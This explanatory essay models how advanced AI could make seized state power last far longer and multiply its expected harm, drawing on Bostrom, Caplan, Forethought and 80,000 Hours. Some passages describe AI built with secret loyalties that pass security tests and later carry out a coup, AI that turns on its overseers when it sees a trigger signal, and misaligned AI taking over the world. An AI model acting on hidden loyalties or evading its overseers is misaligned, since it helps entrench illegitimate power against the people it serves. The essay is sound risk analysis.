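# Expected harm of power grabs when AI could make them permanent

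## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

In a power grab, one person or a small group takes state-level or greater power without legitimate process. Soldiers can do this in a coup, an elected leader can do it by dismantling the checks on their power, and an outsider, such as a very powerful company, could in principle do it to a state. Some of the harm comes during the takeover, and the rest comes from the regime that follows, for as long as it lasts. In the past, that has usually meant years or decades. Lost wars, revolts and the deaths of rulers have ended many dictatorships.

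Since the early 2000s, several writers have asked what would change if such regimes stopped ending. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now the main reason to think they might. A ruler with obedient machines might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, which every earlier ruler had to keep. The harm from a seizure of power could then last three thousand years instead of thirty, so the expected harm of power grabs would be many times greater even if they became no more frequent.

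### The argument in steps

1. A regime that comes out of a power grab does harm for as long as it holds power.
2. Such regimes have so far ended, most of them within decades.
3. Advanced AI could weaken or remove the forces that ended them.
4. A power grab that succeeds once such AI exists would therefore last longer on average, and do more harm in total, than the same power grab would have done before.
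5. So the expected harm of power grabs can rise even if the chance that one succeeds stays exactly where it was.

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. For example, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of losing none gives an expected loss of 100 lives. The expected harm of power grabs can therefore grow even if the chance of a successful seizure stays the same, because the total also depends on other numbers, such as how much harm a successful seizure would do.

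The conclusion is comparative and in some ways modest, because accepting it doesn't require believing that coups are likely or that AI makes them likelier. Someone who expects coups in rich democracies to stay as rare as they are now could still conclude that one would do much more harm if it happened. If AI also makes seizures of power more likely, the increases in probability and harm multiply.

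### A takeover that did not last

Germany under Hitler illustrates the terms. The seizure is the act of gaining power, and it either succeeds or fails. Hitler's attempt in Munich in 1923 failed. Ten years later he was lawfully appointed chancellor, and within two months he had emergency powers and an act that let him legislate without parliament. Consolidation is the period after the seizure, when new rulers remove rivals and secure the institutions they need. By the summer of 1934 Hitler had banned the other parties, ordered the killing of rivals inside his own movement and taken over the powers of the late president.

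The Nazi regime never achieved entrenchment, which is lasting protection against every force that could remove it. It faced little threat at home, but foreign armies destroyed it in May 1945, a little over twelve years after it began. Its end did not restore free government everywhere it had ruled. West Germany became a democracy within a few years, while East Germany came under another dictatorship that lasted four decades. Evidence that past regimes ended is therefore less reassuring than evidence that takeovers were reversed.

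A regime is permanent if internal or external challenges are very unlikely ever to end it, so that it lasts about as long as civilisation does. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain. An entrenched world government would lock in a great deal, while an entrenched dictatorship in one small country might lock in little outside its borders.

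### Permanence as a dividing line

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a case much like this one to distinguish recoverable disasters from permanent ones. He graded risks by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how probable they are. He divided severity into endurable harms, which victims can recover from or find ways to cope with, and terminal harms, which kill the victims or cripple their prospects for good. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, he wrote, but it would be endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

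The argument involved AI from the start. Bostrom suggested that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intellect) and could choose its goals, the group could form a stable, repressive world government that realised only a very small part of what the future might have held. He also observed that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm of an existential disaster by a further factor, whose size depends on how much one discounts future benefits.

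Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised the scheme and made time part of scope. Scope now covered generations as well as numbers of people, up to "pan-generational" harms that affect all or almost all people who will ever live. Bostrom reasoned that, at equal probability, a risk is more serious the greater its scope and severity. Expected harm can therefore rise while the chance of a seizure of power stays the same. Bostrom applied this reasoning to whole categories of disaster, whereas the duration argument applies it to a single seizure of power that might last twelve years or twelve thousand.

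In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes existential catastrophes by whether they lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He gave the Los Angeles Review of Books the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and humanity may never get out. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord also sorts such dystopias by who wants them: nobody (undesired), some people (enforced), or most or all people (desired). If a small group seized power and entrenched its regime against everyone else's wishes, the result would be an enforced dystopia.

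Bostrom and Ord supply the moral premise that duration matters, and matters enormously when the harm is permanent. But their definitions of existential catastrophe set a threshold, which a world dictatorship would not meet if it fell after 800 years and left humanity able to recover. If that regime did as much harm each year as the Third Reich, it would do more than sixty times as much in total. The duration argument covers such regimes because it treats each additional year of harm as important, even if the regime isn't permanent.

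### Caplan's question

How seriously we should take the risk of a long-lived tyranny depends partly on why earlier tyrannies didn't last. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this question in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He had written the chapter by October 2005, when he posted its main passages on Econlib.

Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008) is about regimes that try to remake human nature through terror and an all-embracing ideology. Caplan thought the best thing one can say about these regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. His "deep question" was whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If such regimes are bound to fail quickly, totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. But if the quick collapses were luck, and future rulers could learn from history how to avoid them,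 totalitarianism is among the most important risks to prevent.

Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had ended mostly because of luck. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler would very probably have stayed dictator for life, as Stalin and Mao did. Caplan also argued that economic failure didn't bring down communist rule, which was very secure while millions starved. Reform came when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. The Soviet system might have survived under a harder-line successor.

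Caplan admits that this evidence comes from only a few cases, and he counts the collapses across the Soviet bloc as basically one because they were so entangled. Hitler could plausibly have died in office at seventy-five, but the regime might not have outlived him by much, and Caplan himself expects that the Nazis would have run into the problem of succession sooner or later. The history is good evidence that these regimes could have lasted decades longer, but much weaker evidence that anything available in the twentieth century could have made them last for centuries.

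In a footnote to the chapter, Caplan says that authoritarianism, unlike totalitarianism, has been quite durable and is arguably still the most common form of government. A coup can produce an ordinary dictatorship as easily as a totalitarian one, so the claim that past regimes were short-lived is less secure for power grabs in general than for the cases he studied. The longer regimes last without AI, the smaller the proportional increase in duration AI can cause. Caplan also suggests that short-lived totalitarianism would not be a global catastrophic risk, which seems at odds with his own estimate that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. The duration argument doesn't depend on this suggestion, because long tyrannies can be far worse than short ones even if the short ones are catastrophes.

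Caplan therefore had most of the argument by 2005, except for the role of AI. He thought the danger would be far greater if such regimes could be made to last. He worried about technologies that would help a regime with succession, such as life extension and genetic screening, and about world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. When Bostrom suggested to him that one nation might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest, Caplan replied, in another footnote in Bostrom and Cirkovic, that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly long enough.

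### From coups to lasting power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analysed how AI might put a small group in power in the first place. They considered AI systems that surpass top human experts at the skills needed for a coup, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack. With such systems, they argued, a handful of people or even one person could seize a state, even an established democracy.

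Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators today depend on other people. A few people can sometimes carry out a coup (ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981), but they have to obey its leader, and many others have to acquiesce. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this dependence. Heads of state or generals could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. And a few executives or officials could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, then use them to hack an army's systems or secretly build an army of their own.

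Nearly all of this is about the chance of a seizure, which they think AI will raise considerably unless companies and governments take precautions. They make no claim about how many people would want to try. One reason they care about the outcome is how long it could last. After a coup, the new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI, and they could stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. A footnote adds the important qualification that rulers who dominated the whole world could lock in their control, but outside powers could prevent this if the rulers held only one state. The report therefore provides the premise that AI could make a power grab permanent, subject to that condition, but doesn't work out the effect on total harm.

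The plainest statements of the duration argument come from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. An article on "stable totalitarianism", meaning a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia, states the first three steps of the argument outright. 80,000 Hours writes of such regimes, "The longer they last, the more harm they could potentially do." The article then says that outside competition, resistance at home and the problem of succession have so far kept any regime from entrenching itself permanently, and explains how a dictator with advanced AI might overcome each.

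Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, returned to the subject in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours. She warns that extreme concentration of power would probably be hard to reverse, which would make any harms very long-lasting. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force, AI could keep acting on a ruler's values after the ruler died, and a single world power would have no outside enemies. The profile covers more than power grabs, since great wealth or control over information might concentrate power without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours is also franker than most writers on the subject about what its case rests on. It puts a fair bit of weight on the intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, and calls its more specific arguments about harm "more brittle".

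Both articles treat long-lasting harm and the likelihood of a takeover as features of one large danger, which is reasonable for deciding whether the danger deserves attention. Separating them is still useful, because different evidence bears on each, and a safeguard that makes coups harder may do nothing to make a successful one easier to undo.

### What has to be true

Longer regimes mean much greater expected harm only if five assumptions hold:

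1. AI can make a seized regime last far longer than past regimes did.
2. The regime goes on doing harm at roughly the same rate, century after century.
3. Its rulers are worse than whoever would otherwise have governed.
4. Harm in the distant future counts as fully as harm today.
5. It is reasonable to multiply a small chance by an enormous duration and act on the result.

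## How do chance, severity and duration combine into expected harm?

If all five assumptions hold, the expected harm of power grabs is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = p × h × D

Here p is the chance that a seizure succeeds within a fixed period, such as the next thirty years. The harm rate, h, is the harm the new regime does per year, compared with what would have happened without it. D is the regime's expected duration in years, which is the probability-weighted average of how long it might last.

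A rise in chance, severity or duration can make up for a fall in one of the others. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* opens with the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for only four years but murdered about a quarter of its people. A regime that killed at a hundredth of that yearly rate would need four hundred years to kill as many.

### From yearly risk to expected duration

The simplest way to estimate D is from the hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per year that a regime still in power loses it. If λ is the same every year, D equals 1/λ. The regime is in power in its first year, has a 1 − λ chance of reaching its second, a (1 − λ)² chance of reaching its third, and so on. The expected number of years in power is the sum of these chances, 1 + (1 − λ) + (1 − λ)² + … = 1/λ. A regime with a 10% yearly risk of losing power therefore lasts ten years on average, and one with a 1%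 risk lasts a hundred.

The most useful figures on how long real regimes last come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014). In *New Data Set*, they dated the beginnings and ends of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. They count a regime as continuing as long as the same basic rules determine who can lead and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its ruler. For example, the Iranian monarchy counts as one regime from 1925 to 1979, although two shahs ruled in that time. Individual dictators lasted about seven years on average.

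The mean duration is higher than the median because a few regimes last far longer than the rest. If a regime's chance of ending is the same every year, a median of 14 years implies a mean of about 20. A rough check gives the same mean. By 2010, 226 of the 280 regimes had ended over 4,587 country-years of autocratic rule, or about 5% a year. But military regimes and personalist dictatorships (where one man controls policy and appointments) had a median of only 8 years, which implies a mean of 11 or 12. These may be better guides to what follows a coup. The examples below use 15 years, a round number between the two means.

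A constant hazard rate is a simplification. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, notes that regimes are typically more fragile when they are young. The risk also varies widely between periods. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, compared with 1% to 5% each year between 1880 and the First World War.

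The hazard rate also varies between kinds of regime. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, it was about 2% a year for monarchies and about 13% for military regimes. At those rates, monarchies would last 50 years on average and military regimes about 8, so a group with equal numbers of each would have a mean duration of 29 years. Calculating the duration from their average hazard rate of 7.5% would wrongly give about 13 years. Durable regimes raise the average duration much more than fragile ones lower it, so AI could change the average a great deal by making only a few regimes very durable.

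### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a successful seizure of power, and the resulting regime lasts 15 years on average. The expected time under such a regime is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 years. If the regime causes 100,000 excess deaths a year, the expected harm is 0.3 × 100,000 = 30,000 excess deaths.

Now suppose AI allows a share q of successful seizures to produce very long regimes, which last L years on average, while the rest end as they always have. The mean duration becomes

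D = (1 − q) × 15 + q × L

If q is 5% and L is 10,000 years, then D = 14.25 + 500, or about 514 years. The chance of a seizure and the harm a regime does per year stay the same, but the expected harm rises from 30,000 deaths to slightly more than a million. The duration multiplier is the expected harm with AI-lengthened regimes divided by the expected harm with regimes of ordinary length, with the chance of seizure held fixed. Here it is 514/15, or about 34.

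The result depends heavily on how long the long regimes last. With q still at 5%:

| Average length of the long regimes | Mean duration of all seized regimes | Duration multiplier | Share of expected harm from the long regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 19 years | 1.3 | 26% |
| 1,000 years | 64 years | 4.3 | 78% |
| 10,000 years | 514 years | 34 | 97% |

If AI did no more than help one dictatorship in twenty last a century, expected harm would rise by less than a third. That increase is small compared with the possible error in p, which could easily be a factor of two or more. The duration argument matters only if some regimes could last many centuries.

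The choice of 15 years matters less. With an ordinary duration of 20 years, the multiplier is 26. A stronger reason to use a longer duration is that harm often continues after a regime falls. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy, and by one common measure the median unbroken run of autocratic rule was 28 years. If each successor is as bad as the regime it replaces, 28 years is the better baseline, which lowers the multiplier to about 19.

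The formula also omits the harm of the takeover itself, which is the same however long the regime lasts. If the fighting and purges did as much harm as 15 years of rule, the multiplier would be about 18. The multiplier would also fall if long regimes did less harm per year than short ones. A 10,000-year regime that did a tenth of the usual harm per year would do as much total harm as a 1,000-year regime at the full rate, so the multiplier would be 4.3.

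### The typical seizure hardly changes

In the main example, 95% of seized regimes end exactly as they would have without AI. If the ordinary regimes have a constant hazard rate, the median duration rises only from 10.4 years to 11.2, while the mean rises from 15 to 514. The best guess for how long the next seized regime would last is therefore still about a decade, but decisions about how much effort to put into preventing it should use the mean, provided that it is reasonable to multiply small chances by long durations at all.

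This gap between the mean and the typical case also makes the argument hard to test against experience. If 5% of seizures led to 10,000-year regimes, there would still be a 60% chance that none of the first ten did.

A very long regime would also look much like any other at first. When a regime takes power, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is an ordinary one. Those odds fall as ordinary regimes collapse and long ones survive, but they take about 44 years to become even, so a regime that had lasted two decades would still probably be ordinary. The rulers of a long regime would have had half a century to entrench themselves before its survival was strong evidence that it was one of the long ones.

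### Fewer seizures or fewer long ones

Halving p, from 2% to 1%, halves expected harm. Halving q, from 5% to 2.5%, reduces it almost as much, because the mean duration falls from 514 years to about 265. The two effects are similar because the long regimes account for nearly all of the expected harm. If those regimes lasted only 1,000 years, halving q would reduce expected harm by 38%, while halving p would still reduce it by 50%.

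The long regimes do more expected harm than the ordinary ones whenever q × L is greater than (1 − q) × 15. The threshold for q is about 0.15%, or one seizure in 670, if the long regimes last 10,000 years, and about 1.5% if they last 1,000 years. So even if a given dictator is very unlikely to entrench their rule, most of the expected harm can still come from the few who do.

Published estimates of these chances are rough. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed. The result is about 0.3%. This corresponds to p × q, the overall chance of a very long regime, which is 0.1% in the example above. We can't separate p from q in this estimate, because its last step covers both winning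 power and keeping it.

The estimate is only a probability, so it must be multiplied by a regime's duration to give the expected years of rule. A 0.3% chance of a 10,000-year regime amounts to about 30 expected years, a hundred times the 0.3 years from ordinary regimes in the example. 80,000 Hours says it is pretty uncertain about all of its inputs and invites readers to substitute their own.

It also quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. Taken literally, that implies at least fifty expected years under such a government. Caplan would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. Uncertainty about how long ordinary dictatorships last is far smaller than this 250-fold range. The chance of very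 long regimes is the most important thing to learn about, and current estimates of it are personal judgements.

### When seizures can happen again and again

The calculation so far covers one period with at most one seizure. Over centuries, a country could lose free government and regain it many times. Suppose a free country has a 1% chance each year of a successful seizure, and the resulting regimes last 15 years on average. Free periods then last 100 years on average, and the country spends 15 years in every 115, or about 13% of its time, under such regimes.

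A yearly chance of 1% is probably much too high for an established democracy. 80,000 Hours observes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that few democracies slide all the way into dictatorship. At 0.1%, the country would spend only about 1.5% of its time under regimes that had seized power, though at either rate it would always recover.

If a seized regime has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming permanent, in addition to its roughly 6.7% chance of falling, about 7% of seizures end in permanence (0.5 divided by 7.2). On average, it takes about 14 seizures to produce a permanent regime. With the original 1% yearly chance of seizure, each round of freedom and dictatorship lasts about 114 years, so a regime becomes permanent after about 1,630 years on average. The chance that this has happened is 5% after one century, 46% after ten and 95% after fifty. If the yearly chances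 never change, it is eventually certain.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the general point that if there is a fixed chance each year that a society enters a stable state, we should expect it to enter one eventually. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It also gives a reason to model permanence as something that can develop in any year of a regime's life, because new rulers would not need to be perfectly secure from the beginning. They could first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend their expected time in power to a few hundred years.

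If entrenchment is gradual in this way, the length of ordinary dictatorships matters again. In the single-seizure example, cutting the ordinary duration from 15 years to 7.5 would reduce expected harm by little more than 1%. In the repeated model, the same cut would delay permanence from 1,630 years to about 2,970, because each regime would have half as long to entrench itself. Halving the yearly chance of seizure would delay permanence only slightly longer, to about 3,070 years, and halving the yearly chance that a seized regime becomes permanent would delay it to about 3,170.

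The final outcome is certain only if the yearly chance of permanence never fades away. If that chance instead began at 0.06%, about its average in the model, and fell by 1% of its current value each year, the chance that a permanent regime ever arose would be only about 6%.

Free government might also become permanent. Forethought suggests that some stability may even be necessary to keep bad values from eventually being locked in. If a free country had a 0.1% chance each year of becoming permanently safe from seizure, the chance that it ended up under a permanent dictatorship would fall from certainty to about 41%. The model shows that a small, constant risk of something irreversible is very dangerous over long periods, but it can't establish that the risk will stay constant or that dictatorship is the only irreversible outcome.

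If a hundred countries independently faced the risks in the original model, there would be an even chance that at least one was under a permanent dictatorship within about 21 years. But a 0.5% yearly chance of becoming permanent is probably too high for a single dictatorship with many free neighbours, which could still intervene.

### Would the chance of a seizure stay the same?

The duration multiplier holds p fixed to isolate the effect of longer regimes. In practice, both people who want to seize power and people who want to stop them might behave differently if they knew that power could become permanent.

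The prospect of a longer-lasting regime should attract more attempts to seize power, though not in proportion to the regime's length. A plotter who only wants to rule in person gains little from a regime that outlives them by 9,950 years. Entrenchment offers such a person safety. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69% of personalist dictators who lost power faced exile, imprisonment or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler whom nobody can remove doesn't have to worry about this. The regime's full length matters more to plotters who want to found a dynasty or impose an ideology.

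Economists have studied a similar incentive in conflicts between armed rivals. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that war can be rational even when both sides understand the situation perfectly, because winning today can bring a permanent advantage. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) developed the idea and tested it in a laboratory. In its model, two rivals compete for a prize in every period. They can stay armed and divide it peacefully, or fight, which destroys part of it. The loser of a fight is permanently eliminated, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on without having to arm.

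As a made-up example, suppose the prize is worth 100 per period, each side spends 10 per period on arms, the sides are equally strong, and a fight destroys 40 of the current prize. Fighting reduces what each side can expect from the current prize by 20, half of what the fight destroys. In each later period, each side can expect 50 from the prize, whether they settle and split it or fight for an even chance of all of it. But after a fight neither side needs to spend on arms, which saves each side 10 per period. Fighting is therefore better for each side if they expect more than two further periods, and settling is better if they expect fewer.

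This reverses a familiar result in game theory, where a longer future encourages cooperation because cheats fear later punishment. That fear doesn't apply here because a rival who has been eliminated can't punish anyone. In the experiment, subjects chose between a guaranteed payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, and the game had a fixed chance of continuing after each round. Subjects chose conflict more often when the game was likelier to continue, and the difference was clearest when compared with one-round games.

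The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to this incentive, at least when the stakes are small. It is weaker evidence about coups, because the two rivals resemble hostile states or armed factions more than a general plotting against an elected government, and because the researchers varied the length of the future, not the permanence of victory. Still, fighting is worthwhile in the model because the winner's advantage lasts, and AI might make such an advantage last longer.

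Fear could raise p as well. The political scientist Tingley studied bargaining in which one side expects to be weaker later, and found that the more this side values the future, the more reason it has to fight now. A faction that would never have seized power for its own sake might do so if it thought a rival was about to take power permanently. States could reason the same way. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its military advantages or to deny them to rivals. In their summary in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, they suggest that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act early especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose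 size and timing are unclear.

The prospect of permanent rule also gives everyone else a strong reason to resist. 80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because stable totalitarianism would be so awful that people would make a big effort to prevent it. Most of the people who are powerful today would lose out, and they are better placed than most to resist. States might resist one another through sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which any state that sought sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, so fewer states would try if the threat were credible.

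Permanence could also make accomplices harder to recruit. In an ordinary coup, officers can expect a share of power because the new ruler will still need them. If AI could soon replace them, they would have much less reason to trust the ruler's promises and might do better to refuse. Their reluctance only helps while plotters still need human accomplices. Any resistance also requires people to recognise the attempt in time, which may be difficult if the plotter conceals it or AI develops very quickly.

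These pressures push p in both directions, and experiments with small stakes can't settle which is stronger. But we can estimate how far p would have to fall to cancel out the effect of longer regimes. With 10,000-year regimes and a multiplier of 34, p would have to fall from 2% to about 0.06%. With 1,000-year regimes, it would have to fall to about 0.5%. With 100-year regimes, a fall to slightly less than 1.6% would be enough, and a moderate increase in vigilance might achieve that. Resistance would have to be extraordinarily effective to offset the effect of 10,000-year regimes.

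A change in p would probably change q too, because people who seize power in order to rule permanently are more likely to manage it than those who seize power for other reasons. Suppose the prospect of permanence raised the chance of a successful seizure from 2% to 2.5%, and 30% of the additional seizures led to 10,000-year regimes. Seizures would be only a quarter more likely than in the main example, but expected harm would be about two and a half times as great. Similarly, resistance that mainly stopped the plotters best equipped to entrench themselves could greatly reduce expected harm while barely changing the number of coups.

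## Could AI make seized power last indefinitely?

The duration argument depends on AI making at least some regimes last for many centuries. That is a demanding requirement, because regimes can fall when rulers die, soldiers and officials defect, crowds revolt, foreign armies invade, or new technologies and ideas change what people will put up with.

Each of these adds to the yearly risk. A regime with an expected duration of 15 years faces a total risk of about 6.7% a year. If AI removed 90% of that risk, the regime would last 150 years on average. To last 10,000 years on average, it would have to cut the total to 0.01% a year, a reduction of more than 99.8%. A 0.1% yearly risk of invasion would limit the average to 1,000 years, even if the ruler faced no risk at home.

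### When the ruler dies

Caplan called succession "the key to longevity" for totalitarian regimes. In a passage he reposted in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he argued that these regimes fall dangerously behind if they cut their future leaders off from freer countries, but that contact with those countries demoralises those leaders.

Some rulers have tried to delay their deaths. 80,000 Hours mentions that Kim Il Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life extension. Nazarbayev's effort reportedly produced only a yogurt drink, but medical research by advanced AI might do better. A ruler could also leave an AI in charge with instructions to continue the regime. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s,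 or training an AI to closely imitate his personality, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Most dictators lose power before ageing would remove them, so curing ageing would extend the rule of today's dictators only modestly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, cites a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

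But Sandberg's figure assumes those other risks stay as they are now. As a rough illustration, suppose the average dictator rules for seven years, and would rule for eleven without ageing. His yearly risk of losing power is then 14.3% with ageing and 9.1% without it, so ageing accounts for about 5.2 percentage points. If ageing were the only risk, he would rule for 19 years on average, and if it were removed too, nothing would end his rule. Preventing ageing would therefore extend a dictator's rule far more if he faced no other threats, such as a coup by his generals.

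### Replacing soldiers and officials

Insiders can end a regime by launching a coup, or by standing aside while someone else does. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could remove this danger by giving all its essential jobs to AI systems that share its goals. Davidson and colleagues describe the same change as a way to seize power, and it would be at least as useful for keeping power.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains why AI appeals to dictators, summarising an article he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* with the security expert Bruce Schneier. A general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates, and have governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and Schneier think AI offers dictators a way around this trade-off between competence and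 loyalty, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by doing without them.

Governments have started using AI to monitor officials and to replace workers. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and was pleased that they need no salary and can't be arrested. They also can't protest the way Marina Ovsyannikova did after Russia invaded Ukraine, when she ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

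Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that any of this will free dictators from unreliable people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that was meant to protect emperors and ended up auctioning the empire. During a mutiny like Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay warnings by a few hours without anyone in the palace knowing why.

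Russia's behaviour suggests it already finds such people hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Officials can resist as well. Chinese bureaucrats put pressure on the governments that were using Zero Trust to watch them, and those governments began to roll it back in 2019.

Many autocracies would also depend on foreign companies for AI. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. Gunitsky notes that a supplier's government can easily interrupt such a service. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

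Even with perfect surveillance, a regime still has to act on what it learns. Jie (Jason) Lian, in the *Journal of Democracy* of October 2026, calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem". A camera can find a dissident, but a person still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, disobey or change sides.

These are strong objections to the idea that present-day AI makes dictators secure, but they are weaker against AI that can also do the work of engineers and police. Gunitsky says only that AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that they soon would. Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI, which could do the maintenance as well as any engineer. Both sides could be right about the situations they describe, but it is unclear whether a regime could get from present-day AI to AGI before its engineers, police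 or suppliers brought it down. If the engineers did bring it down, they might keep power for themselves, as the example of the Praetorians suggests.

### Would AI staff stay loyal?

A regime with AI staff would be secure only if the staff continued to share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues explain step by step how a regime might ensure this for very long periods.

The regime would begin by storing its goals in a mind that could answer questions about them. This might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders about difficult cases. Written texts leave gaps because their writers can't be consulted later. Nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, for example. MacAskill compares consulting a stored mind to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution,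 instead of relying on the Supreme Court as we do today.

Copying would protect the stored mind against gradual decay. Suppose each copy of the data has a 1% chance of corruption in a given period, and the regime then restores every copy to the version that most of them share. If errors strike the copies independently, three copies leave about a 0.03% chance that the majority is wrong. Five copies leave about 0.001%, and eleven leave less than one chance in two billion. Modern error-correcting codes are more efficient than copying. But errors aren't independent when one fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the regime would also keep its copies far apart and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

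Even a perfectly stored AI system might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could limit this risk by trusting its least experienced systems most. It would reset systems in routine jobs, as often as needed, to a version that had passed thorough tests. Jobs such as research need long experience, so less experienced copies would supervise the researcher and approve each new design. For important or unfamiliar decisions, the regime could start several copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss the answer. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement.

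Comparing copies removes random drift, but it can't reveal a flaw that all the copies share. An AI might also pass every test and then turn on the regime when it encountered a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AI systems closely whenever such an unusual signal appeared, and examining their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to commit the resources could eventually build AI transparent enough to examine in this way.

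Checking AI staff against the original AI also preserves whatever goals the original had, including any secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and colleagues worry about. Each reset would restore that loyalty, which is a problem for anyone who didn't build the original.

The scheme depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version, because it could rely on AI of roughly human ability, ban more capable but less reliable systems, and use slow and expensive checks. If nobody solves the problem before such AI is in wide use, they expect that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. That might be as bad as a permanent dictatorship, but the people who had seized power would not hold it permanently.

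The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is escaping the control of law and of states, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. His examples include AI agents that run on blockchains and manage their own money and computing power. These examples are good evidence that some AI could become hard for any government to regulate, but a regime might still control the AI in its own army and police.

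### Strikes, protests and surveillance

Ordinary people have often had power over their rulers because rulers needed their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they couldn't thrive without human participation. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would no longer stop the economy, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. The paper is mainly about a slow loss of influence that needs no coup and might be irreversible, but this loss would also make it much harder for people to remove someone who had seized power.

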